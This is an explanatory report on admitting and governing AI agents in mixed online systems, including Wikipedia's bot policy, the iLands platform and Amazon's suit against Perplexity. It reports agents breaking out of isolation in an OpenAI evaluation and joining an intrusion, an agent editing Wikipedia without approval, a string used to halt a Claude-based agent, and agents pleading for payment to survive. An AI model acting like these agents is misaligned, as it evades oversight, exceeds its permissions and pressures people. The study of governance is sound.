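# Governing systems that people and AI agents both join: entry, permitted action and exit

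## What a system with human and artificial participants is

People and software both participate in many online systems. Human editors write Wikipedia alongside bots, which are programs that fix links, sort articles into categories and flag vandals. Stock exchanges match orders from traders with orders from trading algorithms. On the discussion site Reddit, people share the work of moderation with a program called Automod.

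A participant is any person or AI agent that can act in such a system. An AI agent is software that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal, usually on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. The host is whoever runs the system and can admit, block or remove participants.

The participant, or its principal, decides whether to join, what to attempt and when to leave. The host decides whom to admit, and the host's rules and software determine what effect an attempt has. A trader can send any order, but the exchange determines whether it becomes a trade. *Communicating Open Systems*, by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, makes the same division. Each agent decides when to speak, what to say, which activities to join and which role to adopt, while the system around the agents only filters what they attempt.

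### The defining assumptions

Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues, in *A manifesto for conscientious design of hybrid online social systems*, give a definition that covers people and software together. Its authors, who include Mark d'Inverno and Julian Padget, come from research on multi-agent systems, the study of many software agents that interact. In slightly simplified form, they assume the following:

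- Hybrid: participants may be people or software.
- Opaque: the system has no access to how a participant decides.
- Heterogeneous: participants have different motives and answer to different principals.
- Autonomous: participants may be incompetent or ill-disposed, and may not do what others expect of them.
- Open: participants come and go, and nobody knows in advance who will be active.
- Persistent: the shared space has a lasting state, which participants' actions and the system's own events can change.
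- Mediated: only actions that pass through the system's own technology have effects in it.
- Constrained: norms govern the space, and participants ought in principle to follow them.

Because participants are opaque and autonomous, the host cannot inspect their intentions or assume they are good, so the rules have to work on conduct. Mediation lets the host regulate conduct, and designers choose how much to mediate. Noriega and colleagues give the example of a television game show in which players form coalitions to cast a joint vote. The designers can provide a button for the joint vote and ignore how the players reached agreement, or they can run the bargaining through the system too and regulate it.

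Systems that fit the same assumptions can feel very different to their participants. *Characterizing Artificial Socio-Cognitive Technical Systems*, by Christiaanse, Ghose and colleagues, which gives an earlier version of the definition, compares several. An email system gives its users considerable autonomy, a market between businesses somewhat less, and a traditional military command very little. A stock market requires each participant's true identity, while a social media platform may let one participant have several identities.

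### Rules, technology and world

Noriega and colleagues look at any such system in three ways: as a set of rules, as the technology that implements the rules, and as the world in which people and agents use it. Their example is uHelp, a phone app for single-parent families who help each other with babysitting, shopping and school runs. The rules are the community's own, such as the rule that nobody may collect a child without proper credentials. The technology is the app, and the world contains the parents, their phones, the schools and the strollers the parents lend each other.

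The world, the rules and the technology are linked in three ways. First, conventions about what counts as what connect events in the world to events under the rules. In an example from Christiaanse and colleagues, signing a deed physically puts ink on paper, but in the right circumstances it also counts as selling the house. Second, the technology implements the rules. Third, the technology makes the system usable in the world by controlling what goes in and out. At any moment the system has one state, which is the same for everyone in it. A participant's action changes that state only if and when the technology processes the action according to the rules.

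Each link can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI meant about 1,200 AI agents in its internal cybersecurity evaluations to work in isolation. Törnberg (2026) recounts in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that the agents found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI company. On the three-way view, this was a failure of implementation because the technology left a way around the rule requiring isolation.

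### The fish market

An institution here is the set of rules that determine who may take part, in which roles, and what their actions bring about. An electronic institution is one written as a specification that software checks and carries out as participants act. The standard example is the Spanish fish market, and d'Inverno and colleagues work through a simplified version.

Fishermen bring their catch to an auction house near the harbour. An administrator weighs the boxes and prices them by quality. An auctioneer then sells each lot by Dutch auction, starting at a high price and lowering it step by step until a buyer bids. The buyer pays at once and takes the fish away, because the house neither stores nor delivers it.

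The electronic version has scenes, roles and utterances. A scene is a meeting with a fixed protocol. Registration, the auction and the settling of accounts are separate scenes, connected by a network of permitted paths. A role is a position that carries certain norms and powers, whoever fills it. The market has seven roles: buyer, seller, auctioneer, an administrator for each side, accountant and supervisor. Because the protocol refers to roles and never to named individuals, the same specification works for any group of participants. It can also bar someone from combining certain roles, so that an auctioneer cannot buy in the auction he is running. An utterance is a message with a sender, a receiver, their roles, a time, some content and a "force", such as informing (as the auctioneer does) or committing (as a buyer does by bidding).

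In the worked example, the auction scene allows one auctioneer and up to 100 buyers. It has five stages and moves from one to the next after either an utterance or a set period of silence.

Everything in the market happens through messages. d'Inverno and colleagues compare it to correspondence chess, where a move is the same whether it travels by post, email or homing pigeon. Because the software handles only the messages, a person and a program can fill the same role, and designers in this tradition could claim that their guarantees hold whatever goes on inside the participants. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) qualifies that claim by pointing out that designers asserted it by construction and that any verification they did was formal. A formal proof can establish which messages the software accepts, but it cannot predict what a crowd of agents will do with them.

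Some of the market's rules are constitutive, meaning that they create the market's facts. For example, a raised hand counts as a bid, and the auctioneer's declaration triggers the payment. Other rules regulate conduct once those facts exist. These are norms in the usual sense, and they oblige, permit or forbid an action for a given role under given conditions. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) lists prohibitions, permissions, obligations and dispensations. In the fish market, the auctioneer may not buy, a registered buyer may bid and the winner must pay. Excusing the winner from paying until next week would be a dispensation. A norm can be explicit, with a text that participants can consult, or implicit, visible only in how they behave. An explicit norm can be general ("the winner must pay") or tied to a case ("Alice owes 15 euros for this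 box of cod").

Software agents differ in how they can respond to norms. Kampik and colleagues distinguish agents that are unaware of norms, agents that decide whether to comply by weighing their own goals, the penalty and the likelihood of enforcement, and agents that can also reason about the values behind a norm and help revise it. A threatened fine will not deter an agent that is unaware of norms, so the host has to block its forbidden actions.

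If a wholesaler sends a bidding agent to the market, the wholesaler is the agent's principal and the auction house is the host. Christiaanse and colleagues hold that every technical component of such a system has a principal, since somebody must have supplied it.

### Where AI agents strain the rules

Rules written for fishmongers at an auction rely on each buyer having one body and one name, returning the next week, and being able to bid only so fast. None of this is necessarily true of an AI agent that bids for a wholesaler.

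If the wholesaler runs twenty copies of the agent, does the limit of 100 buyers count the copies or the wholesaler? *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) reports a small simulation of this problem. Sixteen software providers and sixteen exact copies of their route-planning skill served eight customers, who posted 64 tasks. The simulation was run under three sets of rules. Under the first, each copy was a new supplier with its own duties and pay, and the market had 40 participants. Under the second, the copies were capacity that the original owners licensed out, and the market had 24 participants, plus 64 temporary executors that each did one task and never held an account. Under the third, each copy was a successor that inherited its source's standing commitment but not its balance, and the market again had 40 participants. The technical record of the work was identical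 in all three runs, so the number of participants and who owed what to whom depended entirely on the rules. But every task succeeded, so the simulation doesn't show who would bear the loss when a copy fails, which is when the choice of rules would start to hurt participants.

Törnberg points out that human institutions often rely on lasting identities and reputations, but operators can replace an AI agent or restart it under a new name. A bad reputation then has little effect, and obligations and penalties become harder to enforce.

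Agents' speed removes limits that needed no written rule when people did the work. Törnberg gives the example of scientific publishing, where the effort of producing a paper used to limit how many needed review. Agents can produce papers at scale without a matching increase in reliable review. Speed also matters in the fish market specification, which lowers the price after 200 milliseconds without a bid. That is fine for software but would shut out almost anyone bidding by hand.

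A person who breaks a rule is usually also the one who can be made to answer for it, but when an AI agent breaks a rule, the one who can be made to answer is its principal, the person it acts for. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, therefore ask for two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human principal. "Thick" identity picks out which agent acted, as a lasting unit with coherent goals. They think thin identity is too little, because an agent that works for long stretches without supervision will sometimes do harm that its principal neither ordered nor knew about, and penalizing some other agent will not deter it. Jack Balkin, a legal scholar whom they cite as an opponent, held in 2015 that the law need only divide rights and duties among human beings. Törnberg is closer to Balkin, since he would base accountability on identifiable operators and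 records of what their agents did. The disagreement is about how well principals control their agents, because thin identity is enough where that control is good.

### Evidence from mixed systems

Most of that is argument, and the observed evidence is older and concerns simpler software. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) reviews this evidence through chosen examples rather than a systematic search. It describes machines as faster, more precise and more persistent than people, but less adaptable and harder to influence. People cooperate less when they know they face a bot, and even suspecting that bots are present can change their behaviour.

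Some of these effects influence whether people stay. In online auctions, sniping programs bid at the last moment. First-time bidders who lose to one become less likely to return, and the snipers get negligible or no benefit. On Zooniverse, a site where volunteers help classify scientific data, a combination of people and algorithms found candidate supernovae better than either did alone, but it hurt volunteer retention, which a host that measures only output would miss.

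The review contrasts bots that declare themselves with bots that hide. Wikipedia's bots are open-source, registered and tagged, and they make a disproportionate share of the edits. Editors who quarrel with a policing bot mostly dispute the norm it enforces, which suggests that they see the bot as an extension of its owner. On Twitter (now X), where bots made up an estimated 9 to 15 per cent of users, covert bots amplified low-credibility content and inflamed political conflict. These harms support disclosure, but in some studies (though not all) a few hidden bots that always cooperated raised cooperation among people. In one comparison, groups with identifiable bots did no better than groups of people alone. Disclosure can therefore mean losing some cooperation, though it may well still be worthwhile.

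It is unclear how far this profile carries over to agents built on language models. Tsvetkova and colleagues say that few of the programs they cover use sophisticated machine learning. At least one item in their profile, that machines resist influence, already looks doubtful. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which language-model agents gave up their own choices when they were unsure and their peers seemed confident.

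### Agents without shared rules

Lee and colleagues also argue that agents without any institution are not a society, however often they interact. This would apply to agents across the open internet that each gather information, post and negotiate for a user, with no common protocol and no way to settle disputes. A society in their sense needs members with their own objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and enough scale and sustained interaction to produce collective patterns. They apply the autonomy requirement strictly. When trading algorithms execute fixed strategies, they count the firms that run the algorithms as the members of the society. They are unsure whether Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, qualifies, because they cannot tell from its public traces how much the agents decide and how much their users prompt.

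This is a definition, so no experiment could refute it, but it affects what safety testing should cover. If shared rules are part of what makes a population of agents a society, testing each model separately leaves those rules untested. Lee and colleagues conclude that safety is also a property of the institutions that agents operate in.

The line between these systems and the open internet is less sharp than that, though. Christiaanse and colleagues count email, which has very few norms, as a system like the others, and they note that participants can still sue in the outside world. Norms can also develop without a platform to issue them. The agents in the OpenAI evaluations developed shared conventions and a division of labour that nobody had given them. The open internet therefore has some rules, but it has no host. In the fish market, the auction house can freeze the account of a buyer's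 agent that cheats, whereas a victim on the open internet first has to find the agent's principal.

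## How participants are admitted

Admission is the step at which a host decides who can join, in which roles and on what evidence. The auction house can freeze a buyer's account because it opened that account, and it could ask the buyer for whatever it wanted before opening it.

### Entry in the formal model

d'Inverno and colleagues split entry to an electronic institution into two operations. First, an agent requests access and names the set of roles it wants to play. If the institution grants the request, it updates its table of authorisations:

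authorised′ = authorised ⊕ {(agent, roles)}

The symbol ⊕ means "override", so a new entry for an agent replaces the old one. A fish buyer who later wants to sell as well therefore has to ask for both roles together.

The agent then asks to join. A process is the software's record of an agent at work in a scene, and the software checks that no process in the institution already has this agent's name. If none does, the software creates one in the entry scene, attaches the authorised roles to it and sets its current role to "guest". The agent remains a guest until it states which roles it wants to play and the institution checks its credentials for them. A wholesaler's bidding agent that is authorised as a buyer therefore cannot bid while it is still a guest, even though it has entered the market.

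The model doesn't specify how the host decides whether to admit an agent. The request operation contains no test that an agent could fail, and d'Inverno and colleagues say only that designers can extend it with more sophisticated access control. The check for agents already inside compares only names, so if the wholesaler runs twenty copies of its agent under twenty names, all twenty pass. The check depends on how reliably names are tied to participants, but the model takes names as given.

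### What a host can find out at the door

A host may want to know five things about a newcomer: whether it is distinct from everyone already inside, whether it is a person or an AI agent, who its principal is, whether it is competent, and whether it accepts the rules. Few hosts need all five. The host of an online poll needs distinct voters and can ignore their competence, while the host of a market mostly needs to know who will pay.

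The oldest tool is manual approval, in which someone reads an application and perhaps watches a trial. Wikipedia and many chat channels use it for bots. It can test competence on the actual task, but it takes reviewers' time and can't show that the newcomer will keep behaving as it did in the trial.

Personhood credentials are meant to show that participants are human and distinct from one another. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed them under that name in *Personhood credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a person and doesn't already have one of its credentials. The person can then prove to a website that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The website receives a pseudonym that stays the same on each visit, but nobody can match it to her pseudonym elsewhere, even if the websites and the issuer pool their records. The proof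 shows that a person obtained the credential but not that she is the one typing, since she could sell it or hand it to an AI agent. Someone with credentials from three issuers could also open three accounts on a site that accepts all three. The closest system in large-scale use is World ID, which enrols people by scanning their irises. It has millions of users, but most websites don't request any such credential.

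Web Bot Auth lets an agent's operator identify it to websites. The operator keeps a private cryptographic key and publishes the matching public key on its own web domain. Each request from the agent carries a signature and a pointer to that domain, and the website fetches the public key to check the signature. A bot can put any name in the line of text where browsers identify themselves, but a signature is very hard to forge. A valid signature proves which operator's key signed the request, but not who sent the agent or whether it will behave. A missing signature doesn't show that a visitor is human, because an unsigned agent can look like an ordinary browser. That resemblance was one of Amazon's complaints in its lawsuit against Perplexity over a shopping agent. The scheme is voluntary, though OpenAI signs its ChatGPT agent's requests and the network company Cloudflare checks such signatures.

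Chan, Wei and colleagues go further in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) and propose giving agents identifiers. They separate three functions: binding an agent to a legally responsible person or company, certifying facts about its properties or behaviour, and identifying the particular agent instance so that this information can be attached to it. Binding provides what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, and an instance identifier is a step towards thick identity. Certifying behaviour looks like the weakest part, because an operator can change an agent's model, instructions or tools after the certificate is issued. Some companies identify their own agents, but there is no common scheme that hosts generally require.

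All of these tools except personhood credentials depend on the agent's operator coming forward. Wikipedia has long run a system that relies on operators doing this.

### Wikipedia's bot approval

The May 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy gives three reasons for holding bots to a higher standard than people: bots can edit far faster, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a faulty or misused bot can cause severe disruption.

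An operator has to apply for each task separately, describing precisely what the bot will do and linking to discussions in which other editors agreed that they wanted it done. The operator should be an editor in good standing with experience of that kind of work. The Bot Approvals Group, made up of technically skilled volunteers approved by the community, then usually allows a short trial. The operator reviews the bot's edits and repairs its mistakes, and other editors comment. If the group approves the task, an editor who can assign user groups gives the account a "bot" flag. The flag lifts some technical limits and hides the bot's edits by default from the list of recent changes, so fewer people will see them.

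The bot needs its own account, recognisable as a bot's, and its user page must prominently name the operator's account. The operator is responsible for everything the bot does. By custom, a bot makes no more than twenty edits a minute without explicit approval, and approval lapses once bot and operator have both been inactive for two years. Operators may run a few test edits on practice pages without asking. Otherwise, any administrator may block an unapproved bot on sight. The policy quotes an editor who compares approval to a driving licence, because running a bot without approval gets the operator into trouble even if the bot works well, and having approval doesn't entitle the operator to do harm.

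If an operator applies, this covers all five things a host might want to know, although the host may know the principal only by a pseudonym. An agent that writes articles would have struggled to be admitted, because the policy generally keeps unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, including even spelling corrections.

### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began writing and editing Wikipedia articles, mostly about AI safety and long-term forecasting. Its operator had not applied for approval. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* gives the most detailed description of what followed.

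On 6 March, volunteers who review new articles flagged text they recognised as AI-written. The account replied that it was an AI agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude through OpenClaw, an open-source framework that lets agents act on a user's own machine. It then posted a notice saying so on its user page. According to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026), the agent admitted that it had not filed for bot approval and called this a plausible interpretation of the rules. It also said it had picked the topics itself and nobody had reviewed individual edits beforehand.

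One editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger safety features in Claude-based systems. The agent stopped responding, and another editor blocked the account. Some days later the blocking editor asked, on the account's talk page, what the agent had been for. Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk page, and the agent answered at length, naming a person as its operator. An editor tried the string again, this time without effect. The public history of the agent's code suggested that this was because the operator had changed the code between the two attempts.

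The agent posted a complaint about the editors' conduct, calling the string "targeted interference", and asked uninvolved editors to file the complaint on its behalf. Editors then revoked its talk page access. It continued on a blog, calling the block fair but the editors hostile.

The approval procedure didn't prevent any of this, because anyone can open an account and start editing without approval. The procedure only binds operators who know about it and think it applies to them. Wikipedia relies on catching everyone else afterwards. In this case reviewers quickly caught the agent by its prose, and the agent itself then confirmed their suspicion.

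Wikipedia's editors had been arguing about this since mid-February, in a discussion that drew over 140 comments. Some held that the existing rule against "bot-like editing" already covered AI agents, whatever the technology. Others replied that the rule is based on speed and volume, and that an agent can edit at a human pace, as TomWikiAssist did. Such an agent does seem hard to detect by speed and volume, but the rule may still cover it, since the bot policy requires approval for automated editing at any speed.

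The agent openly named its principal, but editors could not confirm the name, and an agent could just as easily make one up. Discussing the name also risked breaking Wikipedia's strict rule against revealing editors' identities. A signed identifier would have established who the principal was, if the operator had wanted one.

On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It had made AI-written edits to various articles through residential proxies, which make traffic look like it comes from home internet connections, and it ignored warnings. The account went quiet without explanation, and Wikipedia blocked it too.

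### The vote on AI-written text

The next day, editors approved a stricter guideline on text written by language models. Ta Nea's *«Με ανέκριναν!» Κραυγή διαμαρτυρίας από AI agent* (2026) reports a vote of 40 to 2. The TomWikiAssist block came about two weeks before the vote, although Ta Nea calls it the first application of the new rules. The block was based on the bot policy and on an older guideline from November 2025, which said only that language models should not generate new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison 2025).

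Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them to generate or rewrite any article content, with two exceptions. Editors may use a model's suggestions to refine their own writing if they review them first and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use models to translate articles from other Wikipedias, under separate guidance. A week after the vote, Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted a later, narrower version of the first exception that allowed only "basic copyedits".

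Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, had agents in mind as well as people using chatbots. An agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day", Lebleu told Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. The guideline regulates text and doesn't cover who may hold an account. A person who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph breaks it, but an agent that only repairs links does not, although it still needs approval as a bot. Under the guideline, editors also should not punish anyone based on writing style alone, because some people write like language models. This protects honest editors but also makes inconspicuous agents harder to remove.

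The vote's effect is unclear. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) reports that the share of new articles and drafts flagged as AI-written fell from about 20 per cent in late 2025 to 15 or 16 per cent in early 2026. Much of that fall probably came before the guideline, and the figure excludes undetected text. In AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, Wikipedia cofounder Jimmy Wales proposes that agents alert editors to news they would otherwise miss, but make no edits themselves.

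### When nobody applies

Bot approval assumes that the operator knows where the bot will go. That assumption looks doubtful in a case that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, described on 5 October 2026. The Foundation had found activity on its sites by agents that it believes OpenAI operated. *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* (Holt, 2026) reports the Foundation's concern about "rogue" agents on platforms like its own. *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the agents made unapproved edits, nearly all of them tests on pages that general readers don't see. The agents also tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool, and their traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The Foundation found no evidence that they had compromised its systems or data. If OpenAI never intended its agents to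 edit there, nobody at the company would have thought to request approval.

Other operators know that a host has rules but decide that the rules don't apply to them. Libera.Chat, a network of text chat channels, forbids bots from joining a channel without permission from those who run it. Its staff also assume that a language model might take any action its software allows. Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that people kept deploying agents despite the policy, including some built on OpenClaw. Several of the agents' administrators knew about the policy and had emailed staff to suggest that it did not affect their software. TomWikiAssist had reasoned similarly about bot approval. A host whose rules for "bots" also cover AI agents would do well to say so, and Libera.Chat's staff discussed making their policy more explicit.

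### iLands

Sometimes the people whom agents contact have no way to keep them out. iLands, which opened to the public on 27 July 2026, is a platform on which users create AI agents, each with its own identity, memory, goals and assets. The agents can sell services and spend the earnings on tokens, the units of language-model use that they need to keep running. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) concludes that the agents are working to pay for their own operation, not to enrich their creators. Koebler's *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (2026) adds that the creators could in theory profit too, though many of the agents' emails are about how little they sell.

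In September the agents' offers reached people who had never heard of the platform. Ernie Smith of Tedium received more than a dozen in three days, most proposing to do his research for about $25. Other agents offered journalists a fact check for $20, descriptions of what exposed surveillance cameras had recorded, or a paid explanation of what an AI agent is.

AI agents also contacted researchers, according to a *Nature* report of 25 September summarised by Mint (2026). One agent asked Adrian Barnett, of Queensland University of Technology, for data on potentially fraudulent research papers. It identified itself as AI and promised not to share the data, but Barnett refused because the data was sensitive and he could not know where it would end up. Another offered Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, an AI-generated portrait for $20, pleading that the payment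 was vital to its survival. Jeff Sebo, who studies AI consciousness at New York University, counted more than 50 messages in one week.

The platform's founder, Kaixin Tang, apologised to Sebo and said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. That is plausible but not very reassuring, because agents that need income and can send email may look for customers without being told to. By its own count, iLands had more than 81,000 active agents on 25 September. An agent that emails one professor a day is hardly sending spam, but a few dozen such agents can email the same professor. A limit on each agent would not prevent this, so the platform has to count messages by recipient. iLands has added an unsubscribe link, which can cover a single email or everything from the platform. Tang said that it was still reviewing rate limits and checks for duplicate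 approaches by different agents.

Email has no admission step for senders, so most of the burden fell on recipients. Disclosure gave them limited help. Barnett could take it into account when he refused, but it did not reduce the number of messages in Sebo's inbox.

### Sign-ups, screens and spectators

A small host that controls entry can still have trouble with bots trying to join. Michael Szell administers datasci.social, a server on Mastodon, the social network made up of independently run servers. On 30 August 2026, Szell (2026) announced that AI bots had driven up attempted sign-ups by more than 1,000 per cent in a few weeks. He gave no absolute figures and did not say where the bots came from. His server's new rule reads "Only human users", and he added that the bots "won't care, but it's now explicit". The rule surely won't stop a sign-up script, but it removes the excuse that Libera.Chat's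 staff heard from agents' administrators, and it gives a server's administrator clear grounds for refusing an account.

In February 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced new measures to detect automation. If no human was tapping on the screen, X would likely suspend the account and all associated accounts, even if the owner was only experimenting. Developers could still use X's official interface for software. Mint explains that OpenClaw is harder to detect because it runs on the user's own computer and its traffic comes from an ordinary home internet address. X's test depends on how an account is being operated at a given moment, so it needs no proof of identity. It also doesn't distinguish a spammer's agent from one that a disabled user relies on to post. Bier said that X wanted to support legitimate agents but would need time to do it properly.

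Moltbook let AI agents post and people only watch, so it had to keep people from posting. It was no better at this than other platforms are at keeping agents out. In February 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site could not check whether a post came from an agent or from a person using a simple script.

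### Disclosure as a legal duty

Hosts set most of these rules themselves, but European Union law adds one. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are clearly informed, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. A provider is a company or person that develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service. The duty does not apply where the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and some law enforcement systems are exempt.

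The same article requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that machines can detect. Anyone who uses AI to publish text informing the public on matters of public interest must also disclose its use, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The duty to inform people has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments that summer did not change that date, but they postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and gave providers of generators already on the market some extra months to add the marking.

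It is not obvious who would be the provider of an agent like TomWikiAssist. Anthropic made the model, OpenClaw's developers made the framework, and the operator combined them and started the agent. Article 50's duty to inform is owed to the people an agent talks to. It doesn't require the agent to tell a host's software anything when it opens an account, or to name its principal. An iLands email that begins by saying it comes from an AI agent would seem to satisfy the duty, however many such emails the agent sends.

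## Whose permission counts when an AI agent enters for someone else

Many AI agents work through a person's existing account instead of applying for their own. For example, a shopper logs in to Amazon and tells an assistant in her browser to buy printer paper. Amazon has accepted her as a customer, but it has never accepted the assistant and may not know it is there. This is delegated entry, in which an agent uses its principal's admission in place of its own.

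Up to three parties may have to consent. The user consents to what the agent does with her money, passwords and data. The host consents to the agent's use of its service. Other participants may have to consent if the agent deals with them in ways they did not expect. None can consent for the others. A shopper can't waive Amazon's rules, and a forum's moderators can't consent to a research experiment on a member's behalf.

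### How Comet shops on Amazon

The leading legal dispute over delegated entry is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which includes an optional agent called the Assistant. The National Law Review describes how the two work:

1. Comet runs on the user's own computer. She asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of what the browser is showing and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
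3. The servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site.
4. The browser on her computer carries them out. It exchanges data with Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly.

Perplexity chose not to disclose in Comet's user-agent string, the line in which a browser identifies itself, when the Assistant was active. Disclosing this would have let Amazon block the Assistant. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not allowed in the store. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that the companies had agreed to pause agent shopping in 2024, and that Perplexity later resumed it with the agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser.

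Amazon sued in November 2025 under a Californian computer crime law and the similar Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. The CFAA, which dates from 1986, is mostly a criminal statute, but it also lets victims sue someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation.

### The injunction and the appeal

Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that brought a person's social network accounts together, and Facebook users willingly gave it their passwords. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter, but Power carried on. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their credentials, according to Mondaq's summary of the case. Power therefore broke the CFAA by continuing after the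 letter.

Judge Maxine Chesney followed that reasoning on 9 March 2026. Her preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, barred Perplexity's agents from protected areas of Amazon's store, according to Law360's *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it about a week later.

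On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. It took "access" to mean entering a computer system, then looked at who had entered Amazon's. Perplexity argued that its own computers never had. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers sent the Assistant navigation instructions, so the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's. On the evidence before it, the court sided with Perplexity because receiving screenshots and returning instructions did not amount to entering Amazon's servers. The Assistant could not be the one entering either, because it was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so only the user could have entered them.

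The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* because Comet's users reached Amazon through their own computers (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary people to prosecution for using an assistant.

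So the result depended on where the software ran. If Perplexity had put the same Assistant in a browser on its own servers, the shopper would have typed the same request and received the same printer paper, but Perplexity's machines would have contacted Amazon, and the court might have decided differently. The browser's location is a slightly odd basis for deciding whose permission counts, since it changes neither the shopper's wishes nor Amazon's objection. It matters because the statute regulates entry into computers and does not address delegation.

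The ruling is also narrow. The court did not decide whether a fuller record could show that Perplexity controlled the Assistant closely enough to be the one entering. It left open tort claims, which are civil claims for harm, and said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments included in McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, the law professor who runs the blog, asks where this leaves Perplexity's users, since Amazon might sue them if they are the ones accessing Amazon.

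### The case since September

On 10 September the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request for the full court to rehear the appeal, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). That ended the attempt to restore the injunction in that court, but the lawsuit went back to the trial court.

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the accusation is true, it could matter a good deal, because the August ruling depended on technical facts.

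At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet finally decided whether Perplexity needed Amazon's permission.

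### What other hosts did

Hosts began restricting agents without waiting for the courts. On 4 March 2026, Amazon introduced rules requiring agents to identify themselves and forbidding them to pose as ordinary users, according to Centrum.cz's *Amazon, banky i aerolinky zavírají dveře AI agentům*. In September, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can fill in forms, book flights and pay. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking the agent on 20 September.

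Delta Air Lines confirmed in October that it offered no outside integrations for booking flights and was acting against unauthorised automation, Centrum.cz reports, citing TechCrunch. The review site Yelp allows agents only under a paid data licence, according to UA.News' *Yelp, Delta and banks restrict AI agents*.

Several large American financial companies treat reading account data differently from making transactions. Citigroup doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, but customers can still share read-only data through approved providers. JPMorgan Chase blocks outside agents that use customers' passwords. The brokerage Charles Schwab also blocks such agents and is developing connections that could let agents read balances but not move money, IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports. The numbers are small so far, and Schwab's chief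 executive spoke of blocking attempts in the "tens and twenties" each week.

Other hosts welcomed agents. Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy agreed with Meta to let Muse buy from their sites, and Shopify opened its network of online shops to agents. Parvez (2026) notes in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* that some sites block agents by accident, because their defences mistake them for scrapers, programs that copy a site's content in bulk. A failed visit therefore doesn't always mean that the host has refused.

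### The case for user choice

The shopper is already allowed to browse the store and buy from it, and it is not obvious why she should lose that permission when software does the clicking for her. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a saved address or card number, according to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*. The EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief supporting Perplexity, also says that the users operate the tool. The Ninth Circuit thought an injunction would "impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology.

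Hosts also have commercial reasons for refusing agents. Amazon makes roughly $56 billion a year from advertising, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks more of OpenAI’s ChatGPT web crawlers* (2025), and an agent can skip the adverts. A bank customer's agent could move idle cash to whichever account pays the most interest, which would benefit the customer but cost the bank cheap deposits, as Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* points out. A host that can veto its customers' agents can also steer those customers towards its own. JPMorgan is building its own tool for sweeping cash between accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*.

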